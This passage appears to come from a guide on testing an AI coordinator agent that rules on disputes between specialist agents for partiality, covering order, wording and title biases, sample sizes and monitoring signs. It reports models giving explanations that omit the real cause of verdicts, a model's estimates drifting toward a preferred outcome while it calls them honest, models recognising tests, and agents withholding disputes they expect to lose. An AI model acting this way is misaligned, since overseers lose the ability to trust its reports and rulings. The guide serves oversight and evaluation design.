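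Job titles can influence a ruling too. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) asked six models about two people who had the same eye injury and blamed each other. Without job titles, every model treated them equally in all 200 runs. When one was a surgeon and the other a painter, three models blamed the painter in 146 to 193 of 200 runs. Lee attributes this to the painter's brush, which offered a plausible cause if swung. The title "security" might likewise make an agent seem careful, regardless of how good its evidence is.

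Testing one feature at a time can miss such effects. In another of Lee's scenarios, two injured people needed the only sleeping bag left after a disaster, and one of them had a medical report. Llama 3.3 gave that person the bag in all 200 runs. When the prompt also said that this person was a surgeon and the other a nurse, Llama gave it to the nurse in 198 runs. Some tests should therefore change two features together.

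### Swapping the order

Recent models may be much less sensitive to the order of answers than older ones. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, the five language models from 2026 changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what repetition explained. The two models from 2024 or earlier changed 37 and 21.

Other results are less reassuring. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on which of four models was the judge. The models were older, and the figures do not subtract verdicts that change when the same comparison is repeated in the same order. Models also differ in which position they favour. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on average, while *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second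 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. Because the bias differs between models, a company has to test the one it uses.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of criteria in a prompt also biases judges. The tester should therefore shuffle the mandates in the coordinator's instructions as well as the submissions. If the order changes a ruling, the coordinator has no stable answer and should refer the dispute.

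### Changing the wording

Rewording should cover length, tone and claims of authority. The tester should apply each change to both sides in turn, because the same feature may help or hurt a specialist, depending on the model. All five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were biased against the better answer when it contained padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased towards padding. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one in 68.7% of cases.

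Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. These models tended to rate an answer lower when it had an invented citation, perhaps with reason, since some of the citations were implausible. A tester who put citations only on the worse answers would have mistaken this tendency for good judgement.

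Tone had an even larger effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased the 2026 language models. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

Tests for partiality should separately check whether confident warnings sway the coordinator. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied agents that check other agents' work, and found that an inserted opinion swayed them most when it was attributed to a "domain expert". Opinions worded with "definitely" swayed them more than those worded with "might". On four of five datasets, claims that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than claims that it had succeeded. This bias could favour a security specialist, whose job is to report failures.

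### Replacing a model, removing an option and changing the priority

Changing the model that runs the security specialist may also change the specialist's forecasts, which could justify a different ruling. To test only how the coordinator reacts to style, the tester can have the new model reword the old submission without altering any facts. A different ruling would then suggest that the coordinator prefers one model's style, such as that of its own model family, a preference described earlier in judges.

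Removing an option that could not have won should not change which of the others wins, but it sometimes does when a model is choosing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that was asked how important family is and gave "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. When the researcher removed "not at all important", which had little support, the figures became 75% and 15%. Lee found a clearer reversal in Qwen, which ranked a hand injury above ringing in the ear when it had ten patients to rank, but put the ear patient first in 199 of 200 runs when it had only those two.

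Whether removing a losing option should change the coordinator's ruling depends on the authorised rule. Suppose the company ranks security first and lets sales decide among options within 20 points of the best security score. Three options score 100, 85 and 70 for security and 10, 20 and 30 for sales. The first two qualify, and the second wins on sales. Without the first option, the best security score is 85, so the third option also qualifies and the coordinator should choose it instead.

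Changing the company's priorities shows whether the coordinator follows them at all. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which researchers reversed a priority in the model's instructions but kept the user's request the same. In the release case, the tester should include changes too small to alter the correct choice. Doubling security's weight leaves D ahead of C by 260 to 255, so a coordinator that switches to C at that point is overreacting. Tripling the weight puts C ahead by 355 to 340.

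### Comparing the stated reason with the real one

A coordinator's explanation may not describe what changed its answer. Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and an answer on the other side would send it to a bad one. In one run, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. The model's summarised reasoning moved from 54 million to 52.6 million and then to 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". The reasoning then moved to 41 million, and the model's final answer was 36 million.

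One such run proves little, because unbiased estimates also change. The evidence comes from comparing many runs in which the good cause was above the threshold with many in which it was below. A tester likewise needs repeated runs to tell whether a coordinator's fault forecasts drift towards the date it prefers.

A model's preferences can also bias choices that it presents as random. Asked to choose at random between two leisure activities, GPT-5.5 tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate conversation. The correlation between its ratings and its choices was 0.82 without tools. It was 0.53 when the model could read a clock, because it often checked the time before deciding which times would correspond to which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Software should therefore make any random choice between tied options.

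A model's explanation of its verdict often omits the feature that decided it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as new and the other as old, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted the choices of Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, between pieces of creative writing by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the labels. Mentioning the labels does not remove their influence. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points.

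The test is to change the facts cited in a ruling, and then some that were not cited. If D's fault forecast rises from four to nine, its total falls to 155 and B should win with 165. A coordinator that cites the forecast but keeps choosing D has given the wrong reason. If a new job title changes the ruling instead, the title was part of the real reason. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) adds a check in which the judge sees the texts first without labels and then with them. If the explanation changes to suit the labels, it was not a reliable account of the verdict.

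### How many disputes a test needs

Suppose the company wants to know which side, if any, the coordinator favours when it has no authorised priority to follow. In normal use it should refer such disputes, but for this test it must choose. The tester writes 100 disputes between sales and security, then writes a second version of each with the two sides' gains and losses swapped. Each side then has the stronger case in 100 of the 200 disputes, so an impartial coordinator should rule for security about 100 times.

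It rules for security 120 times, or 60%. A lean in this direction would not be surprising, since *Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that models consistently put safety above human autonomy and transparency. But chance alone could produce some departure from 50%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the percentage, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 60% gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the coordinator's true rate. To test whether that rate could be 50%, the tester calculates

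z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 2.8

The result is 2.8 standard errors from an even split. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about one of every 200 such experiments.

Smaller leans need far more disputes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, the tester needs

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for significance, which a coordinator with no lean would cross by chance 5% of the time. The 0.84 adds enough margin for a real lean of this size to cross the threshold in 80% of tests. With only 200 disputes, the tester would detect such a lean little more than a quarter of the time, so a test of that size can't rule it out.

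These calculations treat rulings as independent coin tosses. Running 20 disputes ten times each also gives 200 rulings, but they mostly show how the coordinator handles those 20 disputes. The errors can be more informative than the total. Suppose the coordinator rules for security in 95 of the 100 disputes that security should win, and in 25 of the 100 that it should lose. It still rules for security 120 times, but 25 of its 30 errors favour security. If errors were equally likely to favour either side, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 3,000 tests.

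The tester should analyse each pair of specialists separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in the total, as they nearly did in Lee and colleagues' study of paired roles. The tester should also count referrals. A coordinator could make only correct rulings, yet refer 40 of the 100 disputes that sales should win and none of those that security should win. Sales would then face many more delays than security.

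### What the tests miss

A coordinator may recognise a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Depending on the model, the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

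A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But Betley and colleagues found that telling models that the prompt was an evaluation reduced bias in the donation task on average, so tests may understate a coordinator's partiality. Real disputes replayed with small changes should be harder to recognise as tests than invented cases.

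A model that grades the coordinator's rulings can add its own bias. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one set of tasks and one of the harshest on another, so measuring a judge's strictness on one set is not enough. Software can record which option won, so no judge is needed for that. Where the tester needs an opinion, such as which side had the stronger case, people should check a sample of cases without seeing the coordinator's ruling.

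Specialists may also stop raising disputes they expect to lose, particularly if they remember past rulings or their developer trains them on results. Suppose the sales agent should win 50 of 100 disputes but wins only 30. If it stops raising 40 of the 70 it would lose, it wins 30 of the remaining 60, and the record looks even. The company can detect this by comparing the options specialists propose independently with the disputes they later raise. If the sales and security agents keep proposing different dates but report no disputes, the company should find out why.

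Rare emergencies are the hardest cases to test. If a coordinator makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper confidence limit), which is 1.5% after 200 tests. This limit applies only to disputes like those tested, so 200 routine cases are weak evidence of how the coordinator would rule on a release during an attack. The company should write extra tests for its most damaging scenarios and keep a human in charge of those scenarios whatever the results.

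### Signs to watch in operation

| Sign | What to count | What can mislead |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Who wins | Each specialist's wins, compared with the number the authorised priorities call for | Specialists may have stopped raising some disputes |
| Conflicts disclosed | In a random sample of all decisions, the share of conflicts found by a reviewer that the coordinator had also recorded | A sample of recorded disputes would always give 100% |
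| Priorities cited | The share of rulings that name an authorised priority from which someone else can reach the same result | A vague priority can support almost any ruling |
| Rulings reversed | Reversals in favour of each side, both on appeal and in a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed | A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything |

A change in one of these figures is a reason to investigate, not proof of partiality. If each of the four had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm every month, there would be at least one false alarm in about 19% of months. To investigate, the tester can rerun the disputes behind the alarm with the names, order and wording changed.

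The company should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the coordinator's model or trains it further. When Lukassen and colleagues told the language model Qwen3.8-27B that most people preferred the worse answer, it changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question alone would explain. For two decision models built on it, the figures were 26 and 27.
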